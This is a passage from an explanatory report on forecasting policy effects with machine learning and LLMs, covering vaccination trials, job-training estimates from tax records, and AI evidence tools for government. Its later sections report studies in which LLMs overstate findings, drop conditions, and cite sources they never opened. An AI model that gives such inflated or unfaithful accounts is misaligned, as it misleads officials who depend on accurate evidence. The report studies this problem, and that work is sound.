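GPT-4o's prediction of 4.2 exactly matches the published estimate for the whole trial, so the model may have memorized it. The larger Qwen3 model predicted all three Ghanaian effects to within about 2 points, and its training data may also have included the published results. But training on a paper doesn't guarantee a good forecast. OLMo 2's publicly released training data include the Swedish paper, yet neither version of the model reproduced the findings.

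Training on other vaccination studies might work better than this test suggests, because the collection contained little evidence about cash. It included data on actual behavior for only two cash incentives. One raised vaccination by 1 point, and the other appeared to lower it by 14 because of a labelling error that Batistoni and colleagues discovered after running the models.

### Copies of the pilot

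The models' predicted vaccination rates looked much better after training on the pilot, with more than 80% within sampling error of the real ones. But their predicted effects followed the pilot's results, including its chance errors. In the Swedish pilot, vaccination was only 1.6 points higher among people offered the payment than in the control group. The models trained on the pilot alone predicted an effect of 1.6 to 2.8 points, well below the 4.7 in the held-out sample. As with the simulated parents, predicted rates could be nearly right in both groups and still give the wrong effect.

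In Ghana the models mostly memorised which pilot villages had high vaccination. The descriptions named each participant's village, and these names accounted for 96 to 99% of the variation in the pilot-only models' predictions. A model can reproduce the pilot very well this way, but the memorised rates are of little use for new villages. In the pilot, low cash raised vaccination by 22.4 points, but the pilot-only models predicted gains of only 1.8 to 6.6 points for people in the held-out villages.

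Batistoni and colleagues compared these forecasts with the pilot's own estimates and with a forecast that no treatment has any effect, neither of which requires a model. The table gives the root mean squared errors in percentage points.

| Forecast | Sweden (5 treatments) | Ghana (3 treatments) |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on other studies | 8.0 to 19.1 | 1.1 to 22.1 |
| Models trained on the pilot | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
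| Models trained on both | 1.3 to 3.3 | 3.8 to 8.3 |
| The pilot's own estimates | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No effect | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Error that sampling noise alone could produce | up to 3.5 | up to 14.3 |

The forecast of no effect did well partly because most of the effects were small. Apart from the payment, the Swedish treatments changed vaccination by between −2.1 and 0.8 points. The held-out results are also noisy, which hides the difference between a good forecast and an empty one:

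expected squared error = (forecast − true effect)² + (standard error of the result)²

If a nudge truly adds 1 point and the trial measures it with a standard error of 2 points, the expected squared error is 4 for a perfect forecast and 5 for a forecast of no effect. With only five treatments to compare, the forecast of no effect can easily score better by luck. Someone who knew every true effect in Ghana could still appear wrong by as much as 14.3 points.

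So the errors alone can't show whether the pilot-trained models learned anything about the treatments. The better evidence against these models is that their predictions varied with the errors in the pilot's results, and that an ordinary regression fitted to the same pilot predicted the effects about as well.

### Ranking the options in Ghana

Suppose a health ministry had run the Ghanaian pilot and wanted to choose among the three videos. The table shows each video's effect on vaccination, in percentage points compared with the placebo. The full-trial figures are simple differences reported by Duch and colleagues, while the other two columns adjust for participants' characteristics.

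| Option | Pilot | Held-out sample | Full trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cash | 22.4 | 13.3 | 12.3 |
| Health message | 0.8 | −3.2 | −6.8 |
| High cash | −6.9 | 11.2 | −2.5 |

The ministry would correctly rank low cash first based on the pilot, but it would rank high cash last, although high cash came a close second in the held-out sample. If the ministry could not offer low cash, it would choose the health message over high cash. Based on the held-out figures, the vaccination rate would then be 14 points lower than with high cash.

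Training a model on the pilot could make the choice worse. Three of the four pilot-only models ranked the health message first, two of them by less than a point. A ministry that followed them would have passed over the best option for one that seems to have discouraged vaccination. The models trained on other studies and then on the pilot all ranked low cash first, which also came first in the pilot.

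All of these estimates are very uncertain, because people in the same village tended to make the same choice. Statisticians measure this with the intracluster correlation, which is 0 if neighbours are no more alike than strangers and 1 if everyone in a village does the same thing. For verified vaccination it was 0.64. The usual approximation for the number of independent people a sample is worth is:

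effective sample = people ÷ (1 + (people per village − 1) × intracluster correlation)

The whole trial had 3,075 people, about 13 per village, which gives it roughly the statistical precision of 350 independent people. The pilot had only ten or eleven villages for each video.

Even in the much larger held-out sample, only low cash had an effect distinguishable from zero, and its 95% confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a gain of roughly 30 points. When Batistoni and colleagues dropped one background variable, which let them include people with missing answers, the estimate fell to 9.6 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

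The high-cash estimate is even less reliable. In the held-out villages, 41% of the high-cash group got vaccinated, compared with 26% in the trial as a whole. In the labelled sample, only 3 of 81 people did, and combining the two samples reduces the estimated effect to about zero. The pilot may therefore have been more accurate about high cash than the held-out sample was. Low cash came first in all three samples, so the ministry could rely on that result, but the order of the other two is close to a guess.

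Expert judgement would not have settled the question either, since Duch and colleagues had pre-registered the prediction that the larger payment would work better. They suggest that $10 may have made the vaccine seem risky, but this is speculation because they tested only two amounts. The ministry also could not have relied on a general rule that cash works. In *Financial Incentives for COVID-19 Vaccination*, Ternovski, Jilke and colleagues (2025) studied all 41,548 adults in a German city and found that payments had no direct effect on vaccination.

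A better-designed pilot would have helped more than any of the models. In a simulation based on the Ghanaian data, Batistoni and colleagues spread the same number of labelled participants over 134 villages instead of 45. This cut the standard errors by 31 to 41%, as much as studying 2.7 times as many people in whole villages would have.

### Who gets vaccinated and who responds

In Sweden, the models trained on the pilot alone predicted fairly well who would get vaccinated but missed most of the payment's effect. Suppose that of 100 people offered a payment, 70 would get vaccinated anyway, 26 would refuse regardless, and 4 would get vaccinated only if paid. A model that identifies the 70 and ignores the payment correctly predicts what 96 of the 100 will do, but it predicts that the payment has no effect. The Bangladeshi loan officers had similar trouble identifying households that would migrate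 only with a loan.

This failure barely affects the usual measure of accuracy for individuals, which is the average squared gap between each predicted probability and what the person did. With about 72% of people vaccinated, predicting that rate for everyone gives an error of about 0.20. The pilot-only models reduced the error by 15 to 17%. Getting a 5-point treatment effect right would reduce it by only about 0.002, or 1%, so training a model to predict individuals does little to make it learn the effect.

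Traits that predict vaccination may also fail to predict who responds to a payment. Campos-Mercade and colleagues found that Swedes with degrees, jobs and higher incomes were more likely to get vaccinated, but the payment raised vaccination by similar amounts in every group.

Stated intentions can mislead in another way. In Ghana, the high cash payment raised the share of people who said they would get vaccinated by 7.2 percentage points, and the low payment raised it by 10.7. Only the low payment raised verified vaccination in the full trial. A simulation that predicted intentions perfectly would have ranked the two payments correctly, but it would also have ranked the high payment above doing nothing.

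Predicting individuals does have one use. When researchers combine predictions with a smaller sample of real outcomes, as Zhu and colleagues did, better predictions make the estimated effect more precise. With the sample sizes used here, the gain followed this formula almost exactly:

effective labelled sample ÷ actual labelled sample = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75 × r²)

Here r is the correlation between predictions and outcomes after adjusting for what the trial's analysis already uses, and 0.75 is the held-out sample's share of the two samples combined. A correlation of 0.4 increases the effective size of the labelled sample by about 14%. In Sweden the best gain was 15%, equivalent to about 250 extra participants. Most of the gain disappeared when Batistoni and colleagues replaced each probability with a simulated yes or no, because this discards the information about how likely the person was to give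 that answer.

A simple regression on four survey questions about attitudes to vaccination gained 9 to 15%, within 3 points of the best model for every treatment. It did so well because those four answers, which the language models were also given, held nearly all the useful information in the participants' descriptions. The Ghanaian descriptions contained no such questions, and neither the models nor the regressions produced a detectable gain there.

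Batistoni and colleagues made 72 comparisons between a fine-tuned language model and a regression fitted to the same data. The language model was more accurate in one and less accurate in 26, and the other 45 showed no clear difference. They suggest giving models material that a regression can't use, such as interviews or accounts of village life, which seems sensible for predicting who will get vaccinated. For predicting effects, they propose training models on descriptions of many interventions and their results.

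### Stronger models and larger surveys

Two trials of one behaviour are a narrow basis for judging a method, and the models were well behind the best of 2026. Batistoni and colleagues used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and they switched off Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning. The newer models in Vivalt's study did better at forecasting effects directly from study plans. But nobody can test new models fairly on these two trials, because their results have been public for years. Two other studies from 2026 used stronger models on much larger samples, though neither measured treatment effects.

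*Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts pension enrolment among China's flexible workers, who have no formal employer to enrol them. These workers can join a cheap scheme with low benefits, join a more expensive one, or stay out. Li and colleagues used a 2019 survey of 15,672 of these workers, setting aside 2,350 for testing and training an open-weight model on the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote out the reasoning for each training case. When its first prediction was wrong, it was given the correct answer and wrote the reasoning again.

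The trained model had an F1 score of 0.93 on the test cases and averaged 0.75 on four other Chinese surveys. F1 measures how well a model finds the people who enrolled without wrongly including others, and a perfect score is 1. For the part about joining any scheme, predicting that everyone joins would score about 0.72 in the 2019 survey, so 0.93 is a strong result.

However, it is not evidence about how people respond to policy changes. The model's input included how many years each worker had already paid in. In one case, a woman with a very low income had contributed for 14 years without a break and needed one more to qualify for a pension. The model correctly predicted that she would pay again, but this is little evidence of what she would do if the government changed the minimum contribution. Li and colleagues tested no policy change and leave that to future work. Their benchmark also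 compares only language models, so it doesn't show whether a regression, or assuming that people do what they did before, would have scored as well.

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models, including some of the newest, on 32 prediction tasks built from six US surveys. Some tasks covered ordinary changes, such as next quarter's spending. Others covered changes after a policy or a shock, such as the 2008 stimulus payments or the loss of a job. The study compared the models with a forecast of no change and with gradient-boosted trees, a standard machine-learning method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. The trees were trained separately for each task.

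On numerical questions, the trees had 19% less error than a prediction of no change, and Claude Fable 5.1, the best language model, had 12% less. The trees ranked first across all tasks, but their lead over Fable could be due to chance. Batistoni and colleagues cite this result as a sign that language models can't beat conventional statistics on survey data. The result can also be read more favourably, because the trees learned from up to 400,000 records per task, while Fable had no training for these tasks. For a new policy, there may be no records to learn from. The smallest open model did worse than a prediction of no change, so the weak models in the vaccination study may have understated what newer ones can do.

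Fable's error was also 14% lower than the no-change benchmark's on the tasks involving a policy or shock. But these tasks score predictions of what a household did, not of how much the policy changed it. Say a family spent $9,000 last quarter, would have spent $9,100 this quarter without a stimulus payment, and spends $9,300 with one. A model that predicts $9,250 easily beats the no-change prediction of $9,000. Its score would be the same whether it attributed $200, nothing or the whole increase to the payment.

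The leading models made large mistakes even on questions whose answers do reveal something about how people respond. One survey asked people what share of a permanent 10% rise in income they would spend or give away. The median household said 5%, while three leading models predicted 30 to 40%. People's answers to a hypothetical question may also be wrong, but an official who used these models to compare a permanent tax cut with public works as ways to raise spending could greatly overrate the tax cut.

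Models can also miss a policy's effect by predicting the most common outcome for everyone. On five of the nine tasks with categorical answers, GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer for every person. If a model predicts that every unemployed worker will still be unemployed next month, whatever the benefit rules, its predictions imply that changing those rules would have no effect.

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small open model on about 100,000 survey records and averaged 16 of its predictions for each question. On numerical questions about ordinary changes, its error fell from 14% above the no-change benchmark to 13% below it, slightly lower than Fable's. They report that the improvement carried over to the policy tasks, which they had kept out of the training. The model's error on those tasks fell from 43% above the benchmark to 13% above it, so it still predicted households' behaviour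 after a policy change less accurately than assuming they would not respond.

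## Job training programmes judged from US tax records

The models in HouseholdBench predicted what families did after a policy. Predicting what people would have done without the policy is more useful, because subtracting that from what they actually did gives the policy's effect. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) uses machine learning in this way to judge American job training programmes.

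Their system uses trainees' tax records to estimate the effects of programmes that have already run, whereas the models in Vivalt's test forecast from a written plan. About 5,000 job training programmes operate in the United States, and researchers have tested fewer than 1% of them in a randomized trial. A funder comparing two programmes will therefore rarely have a trial of either.

### An approach with a poor record

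Without a trial, the obvious alternative is to compare trainees with people who never enrolled. Economists call the results observational estimates and have distrusted them since Robert LaLonde tested some in 1986. Imbens and Xu re-examine his evidence in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024).

LaLonde used a trial of National Supported Work, a programme that gave people with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training and then helped them look for work. In the trial, the programme raised men's annual earnings by $886. LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with men from national surveys and applied the standard statistical methods of the time. Many of the resulting estimates were large and negative, so a funder who relied on them would have ranked the programme below doing nothing.

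The men in the surveys were a poor comparison group for the trainees. They had earned about $14,000 or $19,000 on average in 1975, depending on the survey, while the trainees had earned about $3,000. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba compared the trainees only with surveyed men who resembled them, and came close to the trial's result.

Observational methods may have reproduced the trial's result partly by luck. Imbens and Xu ran placebo tests, which estimate a programme's effect on something it cannot have changed, such as earnings before it began. The estimate should be zero, but in LaLonde's data it generally was not. They conclude that observational methods can sometimes reproduce a trial's result, but a funder also needs to know how wrong the estimates usually are.

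### From work history to an estimated effect

Chetty and colleagues have records of 105,216 trainees and tax data on 327 million adults. For each programme site and enrolment year, they:

1. Find people of similar ages in the same counties who did not take part.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees, the method that did best in HouseholdBench, to predict these people's later earnings. The model uses five years of earnings, recent employers' industries, age, sex, family situation, and facts about the neighbourhood such as its poverty rate.
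3. Use the model to predict what each trainee would have earned without the programme.
4. Subtract the predictions from the trainees' actual earnings and take the average.
5. Measure the model's average error on non-participants who most resemble the trainees, and correct the estimate for it.

Suppose trainees earn $30,000 on average and the model predicts they would have earned $21,000 without training. The first estimate of the effect is $9,000. If the model's prediction for similar non-participants is $500 too low, its prediction for the trainees is probably also $500 too low, so the corrected estimate is $8,500.

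The "digital twins" in the paper's title are these predicted earnings. No language model plays the part of a trainee.

### Measuring the bias

A person who signs up for a year of training may be more ambitious than a neighbour with the same work history, and might have earned more even without it. Tax records do not show ambition, so the method's estimate of the programme's effect could include the effect of ambition. Earlier researchers mostly asked whether such bias was zero. Chetty and colleagues expect some bias and use 37 RCTs that began between 2000 and 2019 to measure how large it tends to be.

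The two estimates for each trial differ only in whether they compare the same trainees' earnings with the control group's actual earnings or with the model's prediction. Three of the programmes show how close the two estimates can be. Year Up United gives disadvantaged young adults five months of classes and a six-month internship, Per Scholas teaches information technology to unemployed and underemployed adults, and a Los Angeles programme gives welfare recipients subsidised jobs. The figures are average gains in annual earnings two to five years after enrolment, in 2025 dollars.

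| Programme | Trial | Tax-record estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Year Up United | $9,627 | $10,116 |
| Per Scholas, New York | $8,747 | $8,497 |
| Los Angeles Paid Work Experience | $2,004 | $1,913 |

The gap between the two estimates reflects chance as well as bias, so Chetty and colleagues remove the part that chance would produce:

average squared bias = average squared gap − noise in control groups − noise in predictions

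The typical gap across the 37 trials was $2,333. The noise was typically $1,366 in the control groups and $795 in the predictions. Subtracting the squares of both noise figures from the square of the gap, then taking the square root, gives a typical bias of about $1,717.

Once sampling noise is included, the tax-record estimates have a typical error of $2,073, compared with $2,126 for the trials. The tax-record method has some bias, which the trials do not, but it uses data on far more people. Its $53 advantage is small relative to the standard error of each figure, which is at least $396. The advantage also depends on programmes having larger intakes outside trials. When the method used only the trials' own trainees, its typical error was $2,257, slightly higher than that of the trials.

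The errors are small compared with the differences between programmes. Trial estimates ranged from a loss of $1,188 to a gain of $27,303, and true effects had a standard deviation of about $5,699. The method's mean squared error was therefore about 87% lower than the error from predicting the average effect for every programme. The equivalent reduction for Astra's forecasts from study plans was about 40%, but Astra had to make them without seeing any outcomes.

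If the errors are normally distributed and independent, the method should put two programmes in the right order this often:

| True difference in annual earnings gain | Right order |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 63% |
| $3,000 | 85% |
| $5,000 | 96% |

It could easily distinguish Year Up from the Los Angeles programme but not from Per Scholas, and nor could the two trials distinguish Year Up from Per Scholas.

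The 37 trials were not a completely fresh test, because the team had seen how an earlier version of the method compared with trials before publishing the new one. *Policies to Increase Economic Mobility* (Chetty, 2026), a set of lecture slides from June, presented the earlier version, which matched each trainee to people with the same age, sex, race, state and recent earnings. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with trial results from 13 cities. The later paper reports a correlation of 0.93 between the new method's estimates and the results of the 37 trials. However, no control group's earnings went into the model, so it could not simply reproduce the trial results.

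### What made the estimates better

The method's typical bias was about 60% lower than that of the approaches used by LaLonde and by Dehejia and Wahba. Chetty and colleagues changed the information, the model and the comparison sample separately to find out why. The table shows the typical bias for each combination.

| | LaLonde's information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model, survey-sized sample | $4,485 | $3,365 |
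| Simple model, large sample | $3,746 | $2,698 |
| Flexible model, survey-sized sample | $3,397 | $2,769 |
| Flexible model, large sample | $3,279 | $1,717 |

The large sample also matched the trainees more closely in age and location, which explains most of its advantage in the simple model with LaLonde's information. No single change brought the bias below the trials' typical error. Machine learning applied to LaLonde's information would still have given badly wrong estimates.

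Work history mattered most. A model given only work history had a typical bias of $3,822, compared with $10,603 for one given only demographic facts and $13,021 for one given only where people had lived. The method is therefore hard to use for school leavers or recent immigrants, who have little or no record of earnings.

Many adults enrol because they have just lost a job, so their earnings drop in the year they start training. Even a long work history cannot show that a sudden job loss is coming, so the model predicts earnings that are too high for that year. Earnings in the control groups later recovered to roughly the predicted path, so this error has little effect on the estimates for later years. Chetty and colleagues judge programmes from the second year after enrolment, because many trainees are still on the course for part of the first.

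### One programme, many effects

Once they knew the typical error, Chetty and colleagues estimated Year Up's effects in years and cities that no trial had covered. The average gain in earnings two years after enrolment rose from $5,198 for the 2007 intake to $12,000 for the 2017 intake, perhaps because staff learned from experience. It was lower for the 2022 intake, at $9,077, though the difference could be due to chance.

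The gain also differed by city. In what the paper calls City A, it rose from $3,781 in 2007 to $13,247 in 2022. In City B, it showed no trend and averaged $6,783.

A funder ranking programmes by name would probably start from the trials, which put Year Up ahead of Per Scholas. Separating Year Up's results by city and year gives a different list:

| Programme and place | Gain in annual earnings |
|---|---|
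| Year Up, City A, 2022 intake | $13,247 |
| Per Scholas, New York, 2005 trial | $8,747 |
| Year Up, City B, average of all intakes | $6,783 |
| Year Up, City A, 2007 intake | $3,781 |

Year Up now ranks above or below Per Scholas depending on the city. The comparison is loose because the Per Scholas figure averages four years of earnings, and the effect of Per Scholas may also vary between cities. Before choosing between them in City B, a funder would want an estimate for Per Scholas there, but Chetty and colleagues have not yet published estimates for other programmes outside the trials.

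The ranking of the two cities also appears to have reversed. City B was ahead by about $3,000 in 2007, though an error of that size would not be unusual. By 2022, City A was ahead by about $6,500, which is much harder to explain by error.

Chetty and colleagues chose these cities as illustrations, but true effects varied across all nine sites in Year Up's 2013–14 trial, with a standard deviation of about $7,000. That is at least as large as the spread across all 37 trials, which included subsidised jobs and help for people leaving welfare. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that a programme's name is little help in predicting its effect in a particular city.

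A local estimate will therefore often be more useful than a good trial from elsewhere. Year Up's trial measured the average effect across its nine sites precisely, with a standard error of $891. But the local tax-record estimate is more accurate at any site where the true effect differs from that average by more than $1,872. If site effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $7,000, about four in five sites differ by more than that.

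This measures the effect where the programme runs, so it avoids the problem of transportability, but it does not help a city considering Year Up for the first time. Under the same assumptions, a new site would have about a one in four chance of an earnings gain below $5,000 per trainee, and about a one in twelve chance of reducing earnings.

### Placing trainees in the target sector

Chetty and colleagues compared 271 combinations of Year Up site and enrolment year to find which features went with larger gains. The best predictor was the share of trainees who, within four months of finishing, had a full-time job in the sector they had trained for. The average gain was $3,040 a year where this share was below 31% and $10,163 where it was 80% or more.

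Year Up's curriculum is much the same everywhere, so the difference probably does not come from the lessons. It could come from the programme's links with employers, but a strong local economy or more capable applicants could also raise both placement and earnings. The study did not randomise placement, so it cannot separate these explanations.

Bias might also explain some of the pattern, if sites with high placement attract more ambitious trainees. An increase of 16 percentage points in placement went with an extra gain of $1,955. Chetty and colleagues calculate that bias could account for at most $1,717 of this, even if it rose exactly in step with placement, which is unlikely. The $1,717 is itself an estimate with a standard error of $730, so the limit is not firm.

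Placement could still help a funder who cannot wait for tax data. Its correlation with estimated gains was 0.42, which would put about 64% of pairs in the right order if both measures were normally distributed. The correlation in the June slides was 0.65, based on the earlier matching method and earnings one year after the programme.

Early earnings are a better guide to later ones. Among people who enrolled before 2014, a site's effect on earnings after two years correlated at 0.71 with its effect over years three to ten. The gains did not depend on staying with the first employer. About 90% of Year Up's trainees changed jobs within five years, and those who did still earned $5,762 a year more than predicted.

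### Where the ranking could go wrong

The $1,717 applies to a new programme only if the bias in its estimate comes from the same distribution as the biases in the trials. Those trials were not a random sample of American job training, and ten of the 37 tested Year Up. When Chetty and colleagues left out the welfare-to-work and subsidised-job trials, the estimated bias fell to zero. That is good news for ordinary training courses but suggests that bias depends on the type of programme, so a funder comparing a training course with a subsidised-job scheme could not count on the biases cancelling out.

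Admissions could also distort a ranking. A programme that interviews applicants and takes the most determined would look more effective than it is, because determined people would earn more even without the training. Chetty and colleagues therefore restrict the method to programmes with open enrolment or basic entry tests. But if funders began to pay for high estimates, providers would have a reason to quietly recruit the most determined applicants, much as the loan officers in Bangladesh favoured families who would have migrated anyway.

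Trainees' tax records do not show every effect of a programme. The calculation assumes that training one person does not change what others earn. Suppose one programme raises its trainees' earnings by $10,000, but three in ten of them take jobs that would have given somebody else the same gain. The net benefit is then $7,000 per trainee, less than from a programme that raises earnings by $8,000 and displaces nobody. The trials would not detect this either, because they too compare only trainees with non-trainees. The earnings data also leave out self-employment, so a programme that helped people start businesses could rank too low.

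The method also needs detailed records and time. By late 2026, estimates based on two years of earnings could cover intakes only up to 2023, and researchers must run the analysis inside the US Census Bureau's secure system. Social Finance Institute's *Using Big Data to Understand What Works* describes a pilot with several states that will explore using their own wage records instead. The paper says the method's estimates are as reliable as those from RCTs. That is fair for average error in the programmes tested with federal data, but estimates from state records would need to be checked separately against trials, because accuracy depended heavily on the information available.

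Chetty and colleagues disclose that Chetty leads Opportunity Capital, which invests in training programmes and builds on these methods. He therefore has an interest in the methods appearing reliable, and outsiders cannot easily rerun the analysis because the tax records are confidential. However, outside research organisations ran the trials used as the benchmark.

An investor who picks the sites with the highest estimates also faces the winner's curse, because those estimates tend to be too high. Chetty and colleagues do not correct for this by shrinking estimates towards the average, because they do not want one programme's rating to depend on another's results. The omission matters little for Year Up. True effects there have a spread of $7,000 and the typical error is $2,073, so an estimate should keep about 92% of its distance from the average after shrinking. If the spread were only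 $2,000, it should keep about 48%, and a site estimated at $4,000 above average would really be about $1,900 above it.

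## AI evidence tools in government and the risk of overconfident advice

Officials choosing between programmes seldom have tax records that show what participants would have earned anyway. They mostly rely on published studies, many of which software now reads for them. Officials increasingly use language models to synthesise evidence and suggest policies, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Some government and health bodies already use Elicit, an AI research assistant, although NIHR's *How can AI support responsive and rapid research scoping and evidence synthesis* (2025) states that Elicit's reliability is still unknown. *Transforming rapid evidence assessments with artificial intelligence* (2025) describes another British government team's prototype, which searches research databases and recommends papers.

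### Policy Atlas

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, once spent two years comparing more than 30 policies for reducing obesity by their likely impact, evidence and cost. It is now building Policy Atlas, an open-source tool meant to let any policy team produce such a comparison in a fraction of the time. Nesta's *Putting evidence at the centre of policymaking* and its other project pages describe how the tool works:

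1. An official types in a policy problem, and an LLM suggests narrower questions.
2. The tool searches OpenAlex, an index of more than 400 million academic works, and Overton, which holds more than 20 million policy documents.
3. LLMs screen the documents for relevance and extract the interventions, outcomes and effect sizes.
4. The tool scores the strength of the evidence, groups similar interventions into themes and writes a summary with citations.

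About 100 people in UK departments had piloted the tool by September 2026. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Kanders, 2026) reports ten users at the Cabinet Office and 40 at the Department of Health and Social Care. Users mostly valued it for getting a quick overview of a topic and seeing what other countries had tried. One research officer at the health department said it had saved a great deal of time, but that weighing the evidence took as long as before. These are users' impressions, so they don't show whether the tool led to better choices.

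Officials interviewed by Nesta, both hurried advisers and analysts, wanted a list of interventions ranked by evidence and impact. Former advisers to the prime minister also said it was hard to relate foreign evidence to Britain. Policy Atlas scores evidence but does not yet offer a full comparison of options, and an assessment of how well results transfer is still on its roadmap. A busy reader could easily mistake its scores for a ranking of policies.

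Nesta's *Using AI to generate policy blueprints* describes an early version in which an LLM rated each intervention from one to five for evidence strength and for predicted impact. The top impact score was defined as strong causal evidence and the bottom score as speculative claims. The impact score therefore also measured the strength of the evidence more than the size of the effect, so a policy with strong evidence of a very small effect could have scored five.

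The developers later dropped the LLM's star ratings for evidence because they were inconsistent and hard for users to interpret. Policy Atlas' *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes the new system. GPT-5.2 reads a document's title and abstract and assigns it to a category, such as systematic review or expert opinion. Fixed rules then turn the category into a score, with a penalty for causal studies that have small samples. The developers tested the categorisation on 90 documents that people had labelled.

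Officials can now see where a score comes from, which is an improvement. But the score is based on the type of study, not its findings. A theme takes the score of its highest category, with caps for problems such as having only one study. Suppose tutoring has one good trial with a gain of 0.15 SD, and free laptops have a systematic review of ten trials with an average gain of zero. Laptops would get the higher score because there is strong evidence that they have no effect. The score also reflects little about how a program is delivered. Kenya's contract teachers raised test scores when the charity ran the program and apparently not when the ministry did, but both results come from the same randomized trial, and so from the same type of study.

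### ImpactAI

The World Bank's ImpactAI draws its numbers from RCTs. According to the Bank, the software reads a whole paper, finds the tables with the main results, and matches each treatment to its comparison group and outcome. It then converts every effect to Hedges' g, which expresses effects in SD units and corrects for small samples. In the Bank's illustration, a paper on cash grants and farm training in Kenya yields 24 estimates. One is a gain in crop production of 0.31 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.49.

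Several of ImpactAI's rules help with ranking. It gives priority to the effect of offering a programme, so it would record the tutoring result from Kraft's example as 0.13 SD rather than 0.23 SD. It also records who delivered each programme and on what geographic scale, which a forecaster needs to know when the implementer changes. Its rule of giving priority to a paper's preferred estimate is riskier, since some authors may favour their most impressive one.

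Seven trained annotators extracted results by hand for comparison, and the Bank says the software came close to their precision. The software does worse on trials that combine many treatments and on tables that run over several pages. The Bank also notes that its average effect, 0.07 SD, is in line with other large collections. This agreement is a weak check on a ranking, because software that swapped the effects of two programmes in every paper would produce the same average.

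At an event, the World Bank (2025) presented ImpactAI as comparing "what works best in which contexts on a common scale". However, according to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the first version does not predict effects, and more information on context and mechanisms will come later. For now, it can rank past trial results, but an official still has to judge whether that ranking would hold in a new setting.

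### From the paper to the minister

Suppose a trial found that tutoring raised mathematics scores by 0.13 SD among pupils offered a place, in districts that could hire enough qualified tutors. An adviser wants one line about it for a minister. Each step between the trial and that line can make the result sound more certain, even if nobody adds any evidence.

A paper's abstract may state its findings more strongly than the rest of the paper does. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an LLM rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, including one on healthcare, articles stated it most weakly in the discussion section. The humanities and social science journals showed no clear difference between sections. The difference may therefore matter more to a health department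 than to a school district, although Thelwall used only one model and articles from one publisher.

Next, the software has to find the right number. Retnanto, Iddawela and Tan (2026), in *Automating Evidence Synthesis*, found that LLMs struggled with data spread over several tables and failed to calculate effect sizes from raw figures. If tutoring adds 2.6 points and pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 20, the effect is 0.13 SD. If a model instead uses the standard deviation of school averages from the next table, and that is 10 points, it will report 0.26. The human coding used to judge the models was also imperfect, because the coders often applied rules that their manual did not mention.

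The summary may then drop the conditions. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes, which in the tutoring example would be:

- "Tutoring helped the pupils in this trial" becomes "tutoring helps pupils".
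- "Scores rose" becomes "scores rise".
- "Scores rose" becomes "districts should offer tutoring".

Broad conclusions were 56 to 73 percentage points more common in LLaMA 3.3's summaries of medical abstracts than in the abstracts themselves, depending on the prompt. The difference was 45 to 60 points for ChatGPT-4o and −1 to 20 points for the Claude models. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

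Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with those experts had written of the same medical articles for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models, which they describe as nearly five times as likely. The difference in probability is smaller. If 30% of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, for example, 68% of the models' would, a little over twice as many. They also counted changes of wording without judging whether the evidence justified them. Changing "scores rose" to "scores rise" is often harmless. Dropping "in districts that could hire enough qualified tutors" is worse, because a district that can't hire enough tutors needs that information.

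A tool that pools several trials may also leave out how much their effects varied. If it reports only the average effect of the 265 tutoring trials, 0.42 SD, tutoring looks like a safe choice, even though the prediction interval extended well below zero.

Finally, the adviser puts tutoring at the top of a list. One former adviser told Nesta that officials could run a search live in a meeting to "boost minister's confidence". In the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, a Cabinet Office analyst imagines a future in which ministers query such systems themselves, which would remove the person most likely to open the paper and find the missing condition.

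### Do newer models do better?

The models Peters and Chin-Yee tested are now old. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven newer systems that search for sources and write long reports with citations. For each main conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support and another for limits and contradictions. An AI judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

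On the largest set of questions, 27% of GPT Sol 5.6's conclusions scored 3 or more, which the researchers call materially misleading. The share was 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be too high, because a person who rescored a sample gave a 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had marked that way. Even with a correction of that size, a reader would find many overstatements.

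The problem was worse when questions asked which of two approaches was more promising. Singha Roy and colleagues suggest that such a question presupposes a winner, so the model drops qualifications to justify one. Their examples are mostly about machine learning, but an official who asks whether tutoring or breakfast works better is asking the same kind of question.

The misleading conclusions arose partly because the models rarely opened their sources. GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%, and for the rest they relied on what the search returned. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match each claim to its evidence, the share of materially misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Neither change achieved nearly as much alone, so a government could require both.

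Models seem better at narrow tasks than at combining evidence. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* found them accurate at extracting data and detecting errors, but unreliable at writing guidelines from many sources. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human reviewer spotted four errors in how results were presented. GPT-5 found only one of these, but it also found three that the reviewer had missed. The models tended to name the same limitations, while the experts named different ones. An official who asks three models to check a summary may therefore learn little more than by asking one.

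### What officials do with the evidence

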